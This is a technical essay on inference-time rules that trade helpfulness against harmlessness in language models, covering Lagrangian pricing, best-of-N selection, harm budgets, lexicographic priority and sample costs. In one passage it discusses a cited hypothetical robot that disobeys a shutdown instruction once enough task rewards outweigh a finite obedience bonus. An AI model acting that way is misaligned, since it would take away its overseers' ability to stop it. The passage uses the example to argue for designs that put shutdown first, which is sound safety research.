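$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big(r-\lambda c\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big] + \lambda\tau.$$

For a policy within the limit, $L$ is at least as high as the original objective, because $L$ adds a term that is never negative when the average cost is at or below the limit. The maximum of $L$ over all policies, called the dual function $g(\lambda)$, is therefore an upper bound on the objective for every policy within the limit. The lowest of these bounds across all $\lambda \geq 0$ equals the best value such a policy can achieve, provided that some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit.

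Finding the maximum for a given price is simple. For each prompt and any policy $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r-\lambda c] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z_\lambda(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\lambda),$$

where

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}}{Z_\lambda(x)}$$

and $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best choice is $q=\pi_\lambda$. This tilted policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with $r-\lambda c$. Substituting it leaves a function of the price alone:

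$$g(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x \log Z_\lambda(x) + \lambda\tau.$$

Its derivatives show how to find the best price:

$$g'(\lambda) = \tau - \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\lambda}\,c(x,y), \qquad g''(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda}\big(c(x,y)\big) \ge 0.$$

The second derivative is never negative, so raising the multiplier $\lambda$ never raises the tilted policy's average cost. If the average cost is within the limit at $\lambda = 0$, then the best value is $\lambda^* = 0$. Otherwise, $\lambda^*$ is where the average cost equals the limit. Binary search finds it by repeatedly testing the middle of an interval, keeping the upper half if the average cost is too high and the lower half if it isn't. Economists call $\lambda^*$ a shadow price because it measures how fast the best achievable objective rises as the limit loosens.

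Suppose the reference policy generates only the six cleaning answers, each with equal probability. Let $\beta = 1$ and the limit on average cost be 4. The tilted policy's average cost falls from 7.26 to 3.45 as the Lagrange multiplier rises from 0 to 1, and it equals 4 when the multiplier is about 0.88. At that value, the policy returns D 40% of the time, B 24%, C 19%, A 11%, and E or F the remaining 6%. Its average helpfulness is 6.2.

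The resulting score, $r-\lambda^* c$, is again a weighted sum. The relative weights are $1/(1+\lambda^*)$ for helpfulness and $\lambda^*/(1+\lambda^*)$ for harmlessness, so ranking by this score still can't select C. The advantage is that a stated limit now determines the weights. The multiplier $\lambda^*$ also adjusts to the units of $c$, so if every value of $c$ and the limit were five times larger, $\lambda^*$ would be five times smaller and the choices would stay the same.

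### How accurate is the price?

The operator has to estimate the average cost from samples. Chittepu and colleagues draw $K$ answers from the reference policy for each of $M$ calibration prompts, and use weighted averages over these answers in place of the exact expectations. They assume that rewards lie within $\pm R$, costs within $\pm C$ and the price between 0 and $\Lambda$, with $\lambda^*$ inside this interval and $g''$ at least $\mu > 0$. If the error $\varepsilon$ below is small enough, the estimated price is then within $\varepsilon/\mu$ of $\lambda^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where

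$$\varepsilon = 2C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2(M+1)/\delta)}{M}} + \frac{C^2\Lambda}{\beta M} + \frac{C}{\sqrt K}\Big(\rho+\frac{\rho^2}{2}\Big), \qquad \rho = e^{2(R+\Lambda C)/\beta}.$$

The first two terms shrink as the number of prompts grows, and the third shrinks with more answers per prompt. The third term is too large for the bound to be useful in practice. Even if $R$, $C$, $\Lambda$ and $\beta$ are all 1, it is about 345 with 20 answers per prompt, while two costs can differ by at most 2. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 240 million answers per prompt. The theorem still shows that the estimate converges as the samples grow.

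Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. They recalculated the weight on harmlessness for 10,000 random resamples of the prompts, which took about two minutes. They used the 97.5th percentile of the results as a cautious estimate.

They tested the price with best-of-20 on versions of Llama and Qwen with 3 billion parameters. For both, the average cost exceeded the limit at lower prices and stayed within it at higher prices, where helpfulness was lower. They found the same pattern with an 8-billion-parameter Llama. For the smaller Llama model, they also varied the limit:

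| Limit on average cost | Price | Average cost of best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | No price works | |

The weight on harmlessness is close to the smallest value that meets the limit, but usually somewhat above it. A weight of zero would have been enough for a limit of −3.50, and interpolating between the rows suggests that about 0.42, rather than 0.605, would have been enough for a limit of −4.00. The cautious percentile probably explains part of this difference.

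The table also shows that the weight on harmlessness rises steeply as the limit nears the lowest achievable harm score. Tightening the limit from −4.00 to −4.50 makes the weight 29 times higher, and helpfulness then has almost no influence on the choice.

These figures come from the same cost model that the rule uses, so they show that the calibration works on that model's scale, but not how other evaluators would judge the answers.

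### From the tilted policy to the best of N

Chittepu and colleagues say that the guarantee applies directly to best-of-N. But the derivation assumes that answers are drawn at random from the tilted policy, while best-of-N always picks the highest-scoring sample. In the cleaning example, with a penalty weight of 0.88 on harm, D scores highest. If the sample contains all six answers, best-of-N returns D, which has a harm of 2 and a helpfulness of 5. This is within the harm limit of 4 but less helpful than the tilted policy's average of 6.2.

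Best-of-N can also exceed the limit. Suppose $\beta$ is 10 and the limit is 5. The tilted policy stays close to the reference policy, and its average harm score is 4.81 even with a penalty weight of zero, so calibration sets the weight to zero. Best-of-N with that weight returns A, whose harm score is 8.

The match in the experiments is probably good because the calibration weights each prompt's 20 answers in proportion to $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is small compared with the differences in score, almost all the weight goes to the highest-scoring answer, so the calibration measures the average cost of best-of-20. Chittepu and colleagues advise using at least as many samples at inference as for each calibration prompt, because with fewer the average cost would be too high.

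A simpler calibration would run best-of-N on the calibration prompts at different prices and measure its average cost directly. Binary search still works. Suppose $y$ wins at price $\lambda$ and $y'$ wins at a higher price $\lambda'$. Each has the higher score at its own price, and adding the two inequalities gives

$$(\lambda'-\lambda)\big(c(x,y)-c(x,y')\big) \ge 0.$$

Raising the penalty on harm never selects an answer with a higher harm score. This method needs no $\beta$, but the operator has to recalibrate whenever $N$ changes.

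### Thresholds at every token

While the language model is writing, SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, maximizes one main score and requires each secondary score to reach a threshold. Its name comes from satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough.

At each step, SITAlign considers ten possible next tokens. For each token $z$ and quality $i$, it estimates $Q_i(z)$, the final score to expect if the answer continues with $z$, by having a language model complete the answer. The ideal distribution over next tokens maximizes the expected main score, minus a KL penalty, subject to

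$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}[Q_i(z)] \ge b_i \quad\text{for each secondary quality } i.$$

The solution is again an exponentially tilted policy, with a multiplier for each threshold. Finding the exact multipliers would require an iterative calculation at every token, so SITAlign approximates the dual function by a quadratic around zero and solves for the multipliers in one step.

The approximation has a flaw. The dual function contains $\log Z$, but the derivation expands $Z$ instead. For one secondary score $Q$ with threshold $b$, leaving the main score aside and setting $\beta = 1$, the two expansions give

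$$\lambda \approx \frac{b-\mathbb{E}[Q]}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda \approx \frac{b-\mathbb{E}[Q]}{\mathbb{E}[Q^2]}.$$

The first formula uses $\log Z$ and gives the same multiplier when the scores and the threshold shift together, while the second gives a different one. If the expected harmlessness scores have a mean of −13 and a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is −12, the first formula gives 0.25 and the second gives 0.006. A multiplier that small would hardly enforce the threshold. The paper's bound on the resulting loss doesn't help, because it assumes the error in the multipliers could be as large as the largest possible multiplier.

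Even with exact multipliers, the threshold would hold only on average over the next token. If two equally likely tokens lead to expected scores of −4 and −20, their average of −12 meets the threshold, but half the time the model chooses the token with the expected score of −20. The next step applies the threshold again and may raise the expected score, unless no good continuation remains.

In the main experiment, SITAlign maximized helpfulness on safety-related prompts with a minimum threshold for harmlessness. GPT-4 compared its answers with a baseline model's. The share of answers rated at least as helpful as the baseline's was 22.3% higher for SITAlign than for an earlier method that combines the objectives in a weighted sum. In a similar test with humor as the secondary quality, the gain was about 10%.

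The earlier method did better on harmlessness, though. The researchers set SITAlign's threshold so that its answers were at least as harmless as the baseline's half the time, but they didn't require the two methods to be equally harmless. The result shows that using a threshold can increase helpfulness by giving up harmlessness beyond the required level. A weighted sum with more weight on helpfulness might have done the same.

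### A budget for harm

InferenceGuard aims for a limit on every answer. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, give each answer a harm budget $d$ and track how much of it remains. If token $t$ adds harm $c_t$, the remaining budget changes by

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, set to 0.999 in the experiments, gives slightly less weight to later harm. Once the budget runs out, the objective assigns the answer an infinite loss.

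If a policy had any positive probability of exhausting the budget, its expected loss would be infinite. A policy with finite expected loss therefore stays within the budget with probability one, which is the safety theorem.

The theorem assumes that some policy has a finite expected loss and that the algorithm finds the best policy. It also assumes that no token has a negative cost, because a negative cost would let later text restore the budget that earlier text used. Many of the average costs that Ji and colleagues report are negative, so this assumption fails unless they set negative costs to zero before adding them. A budget that only shrinks also favours short answers, because they have fewer tokens to use it up.

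The working algorithm approximates this ideal. It generates 128 continuations of 32 tokens, keeps the best quarter and continues from those. A small neural network called a critic uses the language model's internal state to predict whether the finished answer will stay within the budget and how much reward it will receive. If no continuation looks safe, the algorithm tries once more while blocking the tokens used in the failed attempts. If that fails too, it continues anyway. It has no built-in refusal, so it can return an answer that exceeds the budget.

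Ji and colleagues tested the algorithm on Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, with a budget of 10. They also ran best-of-N with a fixed price for harm and with the budget as a pass mark:

| Method with Alpaca-7B | Average reward | Average cost | Answers within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% |
| Best of 200, fixed price | 5.25 | −0.72 | 54.2% |
| Best of 200, pass mark | 7.51 | 0.67 | 60.1% |
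| Best of 500, fixed price | 6.04 | −1.27 | 52.2% |
| Best of 500, pass mark | 7.78 | 0.42 | 65.7% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0% |

In the best-of-N results, the fixed penalty produced lower average harm scores, but the cutoff kept more answers within the harm limit and earned higher rewards. The cutoff was bound to do at least as well in the last column, because selection with a cutoff returns an answer within the limit whenever the sample contains one. The size of the difference is less informative, because the penalty weight was set to 5 in both cases without calibration. Even with 500 samples, about a third of the prompts had no answer within the limit. InferenceGuard did much better on this measure, probably because it can drop a bad continuation early.

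With Beaver-7B-v3, a model with safety training, InferenceGuard kept all answers within the budget, compared with 97.8% for best-of-200 with the pass mark. If the test used all 3,400 prompts in the test set, the true violation rate on similar prompts is probably below 0.09%. With Alpaca, InferenceGuard kept 91% of answers within the budget, which shows how far the algorithm can fall short of the theorem. Both results depend on the cost model's scores to identify violations.

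### What each method guarantees about one answer

Even if the cost model is always right, the methods protect an individual user very differently:

| Method | Guarantee for one answer | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark with refusal | Cost within the limit | The refusal is harmless |
| Fixed penalty above the limit | Cost at most $\varepsilon$ above the limit | One candidate is within the limit, and the penalty is large enough |
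| Lagrangian Reward Augmentation | None, since the limit applies to the average over prompts and answers | The calibration matches the prompts and the sampling method |
| SITAlign | None, since the limit applies to the average over next tokens | Exact multipliers and accurate predictions |
| InferenceGuard | Total cost within the budget with probability one, for the ideal policy only | No negative costs, a policy that can stay within the budget, and exact optimization |

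The simplest method has the strongest guarantee and needs the fewest assumptions, but it can refuse often. InferenceGuard could match that guarantee by checking the finished answer and refusing if it exceeds the budget.

A limit on the average cost restricts how many answers can be harmful, but often only loosely. If no cost can be below −10 and the average is −4, up to 60% of answers could have a cost of 0 or more, since 60% at 0 and 40% at −10 average −4. To limit the share of harmful answers directly, the operator can set the cost to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. An average limit of 0.01 then allows at most one harmful answer in a hundred, but doesn't limit how harmful that answer can be.

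## Can harmlessness simply come first?

Pass marks, average limits and harm budgets all require a number for how much harm is tolerable. An operator who doesn't want to choose one can rank the candidates by harmlessness and use helpfulness only to break ties. This is the lexicographic rule, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. With harmlessness score $h$ and helpfulness score $r$, candidate $y$ ranks above $y'$ when

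$$h(x,y) > h(x,y'), \quad\text{or}\quad h(x,y) = h(x,y') \ \text{ and }\ r(x,y) > r(x,y').$$

Of the six answers about household cleaners, the rule picks E, the refusal with the helpline number, which scores 9 for harmlessness and 2 for helpfulness. It would still pick E over D if D scored 1,000 for helpfulness. The rule never picks a dominated candidate, and the two scores don't have to share a scale, because stretching either one leaves the choice unchanged.

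### Ties almost never occur

Reward models output numbers with many decimal places, so two different answers hardly ever get exactly the same score. Without ties, the rule never uses the helpfulness scores and becomes best-of-N on harmlessness alone. Low-precision arithmetic does produce some ties. The 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, rounds scores between 4 and 8 to multiples of 1/32. But those ties come from the number format, not from how harmful the answers are.

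The smallest difference in harmlessness therefore determines which answer the rule returns, even if that difference is only noise. The three poems used earlier have harmlessness scores of 8.00, 8.03 and 8.04, so the rule returns the third, although it is the least helpful. On a Bradley–Terry scale, its lead of 0.04 over the first poem means that 51% of annotators would call it the more harmless of the two.

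When the most harmless answer is always chosen, its helpfulness depends on how the two scores are correlated. Suppose they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The highest of 16 harmlessness scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer's helpfulness score is on average $1.77\rho$ standard deviations above the mean helpfulness score. If the scores are independent, the chosen answer is on average no more helpful than a random one. With a correlation of −0.5, it is on average 0.88 standard deviations less helpful.

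### Tolerances, bands and caps

One repair is to treat candidates as tied if they come close to the best harmlessness score. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use this method to choose actions. Their algorithm finds the best value of the top-priority reward, keeps every action within a tolerance $\tau$ of it, and repeats the process among the remaining actions for the next reward. For candidates, the rule becomes

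$$y^* = \arg\max_{i:\; h(x,y_i)\,\ge\, \max_j h(x,y_j)-\tau} r(x,y_i).$$

With a tolerance of 1 point, D and E remain, and D wins because it is more helpful. C wins once the tolerance reaches 3 points, B at 5 and A at 7.

The chosen answer is at most $\tau$ less harmless than the most harmless one. But the losses can add up over many decisions in a row, as when an operator applies the rule to successive blocks of text. Skalse and colleagues prove a long-run bound of $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 0.01 per step can lead to a long-run loss of one point.

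The tolerance sets a pass mark relative to the best harmlessness score in the batch. As Skalse and colleagues point out, the operator therefore doesn't need to know in advance what level of safety is attainable. But the rule has no minimum score, so if every candidate is dangerous, it returns one of the less dangerous ones. Sampling more candidates tends to raise the best harmlessness score, so the same tolerance becomes stricter as $N$ grows.

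The operator can use the Bradley–Terry model to help set the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1, the operator ignores score differences large enough that annotators would split 73 to 27. To ignore only splits closer than 55 to 45, the operator would need a tolerance of about 0.2.

Another repair is to round harmlessness into bands, but the winner can then depend on where the bands start. If each band is two points wide and the first starts at 0, D and E share the band from 8 to 10, and D wins. If the first starts at 1, D falls into the band from 7 to 9 and E into the next one, so E wins. Rounding can also separate close scores and equate distant ones. With bands starting at 0, 7.99 and 8.01 fall into different bands, while 8.01 and 9.99 count as equal.

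The operator can also cap harmlessness at a level that is safe enough, replacing $h$ with $\min(h,c)$. With a cap of 6, candidates C, D and E all score 6, so the rule picks C, the most helpful of the three. If at least one candidate reaches the cap, the choice is the same as with a pass mark at that level. If none does, the cap changes nothing and the rule returns the safest candidate, whereas a pass mark rejects them all. The penalty rule that Pandit and colleagues propose behaves the same way if the penalty is large enough.

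The table compares these rules on the original six candidates and on two variations. One adds a bare refusal that scores 0 for helpfulness and 9.9 for harmlessness, and the other lowers all six harmlessness scores by 5.

| Rule | Six candidates | Refusal added | Harmlessness 5 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | E | The refusal | E |
| Tolerance of 1 | D | E | D |
| Bands of 2, starting at 0 | D | D | E |
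| Cap at 6 | C | C | E |
| Pass mark of 6 | C | C | None |

### Why the tolerance starts from the best score

Applying the tolerance to pairs of candidates can produce a cycle. Under this rule, the more helpful candidate wins if the two harmlessness scores differ by at most 2, and otherwise the more harmless one wins. B beats C because their harmlessness scores of 4 and 6 are close enough and B is more helpful. C beats D for the same reason. But D beats B because D's harmlessness score is 4 higher than B's. If a program compares two of these candidates and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins.

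Measuring from the best score prevents such cycles because the same mark applies to every candidate, and helpfulness alone ranks those that pass. With B, C and D, the mark is 6, so C and D pass and C wins. But the choice can still depend on a losing candidate. Adding E raises the mark to 7, which excludes C and makes D the winner. Bands and caps avoid both problems because each candidate's band or capped score depends only on its own harmlessness.

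### No single score can express strict priority

For a fixed batch of answers, a weighted sum can act as strict priority if the weight on harmlessness is large enough. For the cleaning answers, E wins once a point of harmlessness is worth more than 3 points of helpfulness. For the three poems, the exchange rate has to exceed 300, because the third poem scores 3 points lower than the second for helpfulness and only 0.01 higher for harmlessness. Each time the harmlessness gap halves, the required rate doubles, so no finite rate works for every possible batch.

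The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function can represent a lexicographic order on continuous scores. Suppose such a function $u(h,r)$ existed. For every harmlessness score $h$, an answer with helpfulness 1 would have to rank above one with helpfulness 0, leaving a gap between $u(h,0)$ and $u(h,1)$. The gaps for different values of $h$ couldn't overlap, because any answer with higher harmlessness ranks above any answer with lower harmlessness. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every value of $h$ would have a fraction of its own. But there are more real values of $h$ than fractions, so the function can't exist.

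The result depends on using real numbers. Rizza studies utility functions whose values can include infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. If $\varepsilon$ is infinitesimal, $h + \varepsilon r$ represents the lexicographic order exactly.

The obstacle also disappears if harmlessness takes only a few values. *BSO* (2026), a paper on safety training, labels each answer safe ($s=0$) or unsafe ($s=1$) and uses the reward $r - Cs$, where $r$ is the helpfulness score. Its ideal policy gives unsafe answers some probability at any finite $C$, so strict safety requires $C$ to grow without bound. A finite $C$ is enough when choosing the best answer from a batch. Any $C$ larger than the difference between the batch's highest and lowest helpfulness scores ranks every safe answer above every unsafe one, and the safe answers are ranked by helpfulness because they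 all have $s=0$.

### When strict priority is rational

A lexicographic order can still be a consistent way to make decisions under uncertainty. Standard expected utility theory rests on four axioms about lotteries. Completeness requires that any two lotteries can be compared, and transitivity rules out cycles. The third axiom, independence, is also used in Harsanyi's theorem. Continuity requires that if $p$ is at least as good as $q$ and $q$ is at least as good as $r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

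Giving safety strict priority violates only one of the four axioms of expected utility, continuity. Continuity implies that, for some chance of poisoning above zero, a gamble between an excellent answer and a fatal poisoning is as good as a mediocre answer for certain. Someone who gives safety strict priority would reject the gamble however small that chance was. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that anyone who accepts the other three axioms still ranks lotteries by expected utility, but each utility may be a list of numbers compared lexicographically, so that later numbers matter only when the earlier ones tie.

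Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the list is. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a condition under which two numbers are enough. Their "Safety First" axiom introduces one unsafe outcome $o^\dagger$ and requires, for any safe lotteries $p$ and $q$ and any probability $\varepsilon > 0$, that

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q.$$

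Any chance of the unsafe outcome therefore makes a lottery worse than every safe one. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, the better lottery is the one with the higher probability of safety or, if those probabilities are equal, the one with the higher expected utility given safety.

Shakerinava and colleagues contrast this with a limit on an average, which breaks independence as well as continuity. The best policy under such a limit may have to choose at random, as in the earlier coin toss between B and D. A lexicographic order always has a best policy that never randomizes, at least in finite problems with discounting.

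However, the theorem offers little support for ranking answers by a harmlessness model. Its first number is the probability of avoiding one catastrophic outcome, whereas a Bradley–Terry score predicts which of two answers annotators would call more harmless. Ties are also common in the theorem's setting, because every outcome except the catastrophe counts as equally safe. In the paper's example, several routes have exactly the same risk, so the planner can choose the most rewarding one. Even an accurate model of the probability of catastrophe would seldom produce an exact tie between two answers.

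### Should any amount of helpfulness outweigh harm?

The moral case for strict priority is that some harms are unacceptable whatever the benefit. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *SPA*, a paper on a training method, that for high-stakes questions even a slight loss of harmlessness can be ethically unacceptable. Trading harmlessness against helpfulness at any finite rate permits such a loss if the gain in helpfulness is large enough. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with a route planner that must cross a map containing an unsafe area. With a penalty for risk, the planner cuts through part of the area because the shorter path makes up for the penalty, whereas with strict priority it goes around.

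Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add an argument about accumulated rewards, using the example of a robot that should obey an instruction to shut down. Suppose obeying earns a bonus of 10 and each task the robot could finish by disobeying is worth 3. Four tasks are then enough to outweigh the bonus. Any finite bonus fails if there are enough tasks, while an infinite bonus makes all the options that include it equally good, so the robot can no longer choose between tasks. A lexicographic order avoids both problems. The argument is weaker for choosing one answer to one prompt, because a bounded helpfulness score can't accumulate across tasks.

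The main objection is that almost everything carries some risk. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must never kill and is asked to drive to fetch a coffee. Driving always has some chance of killing someone, so a strict reading of the rule would forbid the trip. Similarly, putting harmlessness strictly first would mean choosing a useless answer with a one-in-two-billion chance of causing an injury over an excellent answer with a one-in-a-billion chance.

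Refusing can be risky too. Someone who asks which cleaners are dangerous to mix and receives E may mix them. If the harmlessness model scores answers only on what they could help someone do, its top-ranked answer may leave the user in more danger than D would.

Benavoli and colleagues defend strict priority for shutdown because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. They consider strict priority much harder to apply to vague requirements such as harmlessness. Shakerinava and colleagues restrict lexicographic objectives to cases where trade-offs are impossible, and concede that such cases may be uncommon. A cap addresses the objection about tiny risks, but the operator must then decide what counts as safe enough, a choice that strict priority was supposed to avoid.

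### Systems that put safety first

The reward that Meta used to train Llama 2's chat models in 2023 resembles a capped lexicographic rule. *Llama 2* switches from the helpfulness score to the safety score if the prompt has a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15. Both scores lie between 0 and 1. On tagged prompts, only the safety score counts, as under strict priority without ties. The rule isn't lexicographic, though, because on other prompts it can favour an unsafe answer. An answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while an answer with a safety score of 0.90 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05. Adding 1 to the reward whenever it is the helpfulness score would fix this on untagged prompts, because every answer that reached 0.15 for safety would then beat every answer that didn't, just as with a cap at 0.15.

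The threshold also missed many unsafe answers. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low. On untagged prompts, an unsafe answer that scored above the threshold would receive its full helpfulness score.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a simpler switch. Each general training prompt belongs to either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset, and its answers receive only the corresponding reward. No answer receives both rewards, so neither takes priority.

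ProSocialAlign works at inference time and aims for supportive answers to people in distress. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *ProSocialAlign*, describe it as "lexicographic constrained generation", in which hard constraints first remove harmful continuations. The method they implement has no such constraints. They fine-tune a copy of the language model on harmful answers, find the weights that change most, and subtract a multiple of those changes from the original model. A reward model then guides the adjusted model towards empathy, sensitivity, truthfulness, helpfulness and a non-judgmental tone, in proportions that the user sets. The probability of the next token $z$ is proportional to

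$$\pi'(z \mid x, y_{<t})\; \rho_v(z \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi'$ is the adjusted model, $\rho_v$ is the reward model's probability under the user's weights $v$, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the guidance. Neither step sets the probability of a harmful token to zero. The logarithm of the product is a weighted sum, so a high enough $\rho_v$ can make up for a low $\pi'$.

Banerjee and colleagues mainly measured how well the answers matched the user's weights, using a weighted sum of reward scores for the five qualities. With Llama 3, ProSocialAlign scored highest on all five datasets. On the paper's own benchmark, it scored 0.829, compared with 0.693 for putting the weights in the prompt. Banerjee and colleagues also claim the best scores with Mistral, but a variant of the method scored higher on three of the five datasets. These scores don't test strict priority, because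 a weighted sum lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another.

Self-Priority Alignment, the training method in *SPA*, is the only one of these systems with a strictly lexicographic step. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, rates each from 1 to 10 for harmlessness and helpfulness, and then writes an improved answer. To build training pairs, Huang and colleagues prefer the answer with the higher harmlessness rating and use helpfulness to break ties, which occur because the ratings are whole numbers. A weighted sum gives the same order if harmlessness has more than nine times the weight of helpfulness.

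Other steps reduce the effect of putting harmlessness first. The method drops a prompt unless the improved answer beats all the others on both ratings, so any pair that includes the improved answer involves no trade-off. It also gives more weight to pairs with a larger difference in total rating. If one answer is three points more harmless and three points less helpful than another, their totals are equal and the pair has no effect on training.

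On one set of safety-related prompts, the method raised Llama 3.1's harmlessness from 9.62 to 9.90 and its helpfulness from 5.23 to 7.14, as rated by GPT-4o. Training on pairs ordered by a weighted sum, with nine times as much weight on harmlessness, also reached 9.90 for harmlessness but only 6.17 for helpfulness. The weighted-sum method didn't use the improved answers, which may explain its lower helpfulness.

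On WildGuard, a harder set of prompts, Llama 3.1 trained to imitate the preferred answers scored 9.79 for harmlessness and 3.20 for helpfulness. The full method scored 8.85 and 6.22. If harmlessness strictly comes first, the imitation-trained model is better. The full method is better only if a point of harmlessness is worth less than about 3.2 points of helpfulness.

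## How many samples does a second reward model cost?

The most helpful candidate is rarely also the most harmless, so an operator who adds a harmlessness model has to accept a less helpful answer or draw more candidates. A simple statistical model gives the number of extra candidates needed.

### Gains on one score and on two

Suppose the scores of the reference policy's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution, and measure each score in standard deviations above its mean. A random answer then averages 0, and the best of $N$ answers averages

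$$e_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. For 16 samples this is 1.77. For 256 samples it is 2.83, so the first 16 samples gain more than the next 240.

Now suppose there are two scores with correlation $r$, and the operator picks the candidate with the highest sum. The sum has variance $2+2r$, so the winner's sum averages $e_N\sqrt{2(1+r)}$. Neither score has an advantage over the other, so each accounts for half of that:

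$$\text{gain on each score} = e_N\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}.$$

The last column of the table shows how many samples it takes to gain 1.77 on both scores, the same gain that 16 samples give on one score.

| Correlation between the scores | Gain on each with 16 samples | Samples for a gain of 1.77 on each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1.76 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 1.53 | 30 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 97 |
| −0.25 | 1.08 | about 310 |
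| −0.5 | 0.88 | about 2,900 |

No other selection rule can gain 1.77 on both scores with fewer samples than picking the answer with the highest sum. Such a rule would gain 3.53 on the sum, and for any given number of samples, picking the highest sum already gives the largest possible gain on the sum.

A second reward model therefore requires almost no extra samples when it nearly duplicates the first, as with the correlation of 0.98 that Tsoi and Dönmez measured between helpfulness and correctness. It requires many more when the scores conflict, which is when the operator most needs a second model. With $K$ independent scores, the gain on each is $e_N/\sqrt{K}$, so matching a gain of 1.77 takes about 540 samples for three scores and 2,900 for four.

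An operator who stays at 16 samples gets less helpful answers instead. If the helpfulness and harmlessness scores have a correlation of −0.5, switching from helpfulness alone to equal weights lowers average helpfulness from 1.77 to 0.88 and raises average harmlessness from −0.88 to 0.88.

The larger sample sizes depend heavily on the assumption that scores are normally distributed, because they rely on answers that turn up once in several thousand draws. A score with a ceiling, such as a probability of being safe, stops rising after far fewer draws. Larger samples also risk overoptimization, as Huang, Block and colleagues prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025).

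### How many samples a pass mark needs

With a pass mark, the number of samples needed depends on the pass rate $q$, the probability that a random answer to the prompt reaches the mark. On average $Nq$ of the $N$ candidates pass, and the probability that none does is $(1-q)^N$. For 16 candidates, this probability is 0.03% when $q = 0.4$ and 44% when $q = 0.05$. Keeping it below 1% takes 10 samples at a pass rate of 0.4, 90 at 0.05 and 459 at 0.01.

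The passing candidates then compete on helpfulness. If passing has nothing to do with helpfulness, an operator needs about $16/q$ samples to have 16 of them to choose from, which is 40 at a pass rate of 0.4 and 320 at 0.05. A correlation between harmlessness and helpfulness changes this, because the candidates that pass are then no longer typical. The table gives the average helpfulness of the chosen answer with 16 candidates, leaving out the cases where none passes and again assuming normal scores:

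| Correlation | Pass rate 0.4 | Pass rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.8 |

In the bottom right cell, usually only one or two answers pass, and they average about one standard deviation below the mean in helpfulness. A single unfiltered sample would be more helpful on average.

With independent scores and a pass rate of 0.4, the pass mark and equal weights give almost the same helpfulness, 1.27 and 1.25. Average harmlessness is lower with the pass mark, at 0.97 compared with 1.25 for equal weights, but every answer meets a minimum.

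### Why hard prompts dominate the bill

An operator who keeps sampling until an answer passes needs $1/q$ samples on average for a prompt with pass rate $q$. Suppose 90% of prompts have a pass rate of 0.4 and the other 10% have a pass rate of 0.01. The easy prompts take 2.5 samples each on average and the hard ones take 100, so the hard prompts use about 82% of all samples. This imbalance isn't visible in the average pass rate, which is 36%.

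The best-of-N results that Ji and colleagues report for Alpaca-7B suggest a similar spread in pass rates across prompts. A single sample stayed within the harm budget on 29.5% of prompts, but 39.9% of prompts still had no passing answer after 200 samples. If every prompt had a 29.5% pass rate, 20 samples would leave fewer than one prompt in a thousand without a passing answer. Going from 200 to 500 samples produced a passing answer for another 5.6% of prompts and required about 5,400 extra answers for each of them. Drawing the extra samples only where the first 200 had failed would still have required about 2,100.

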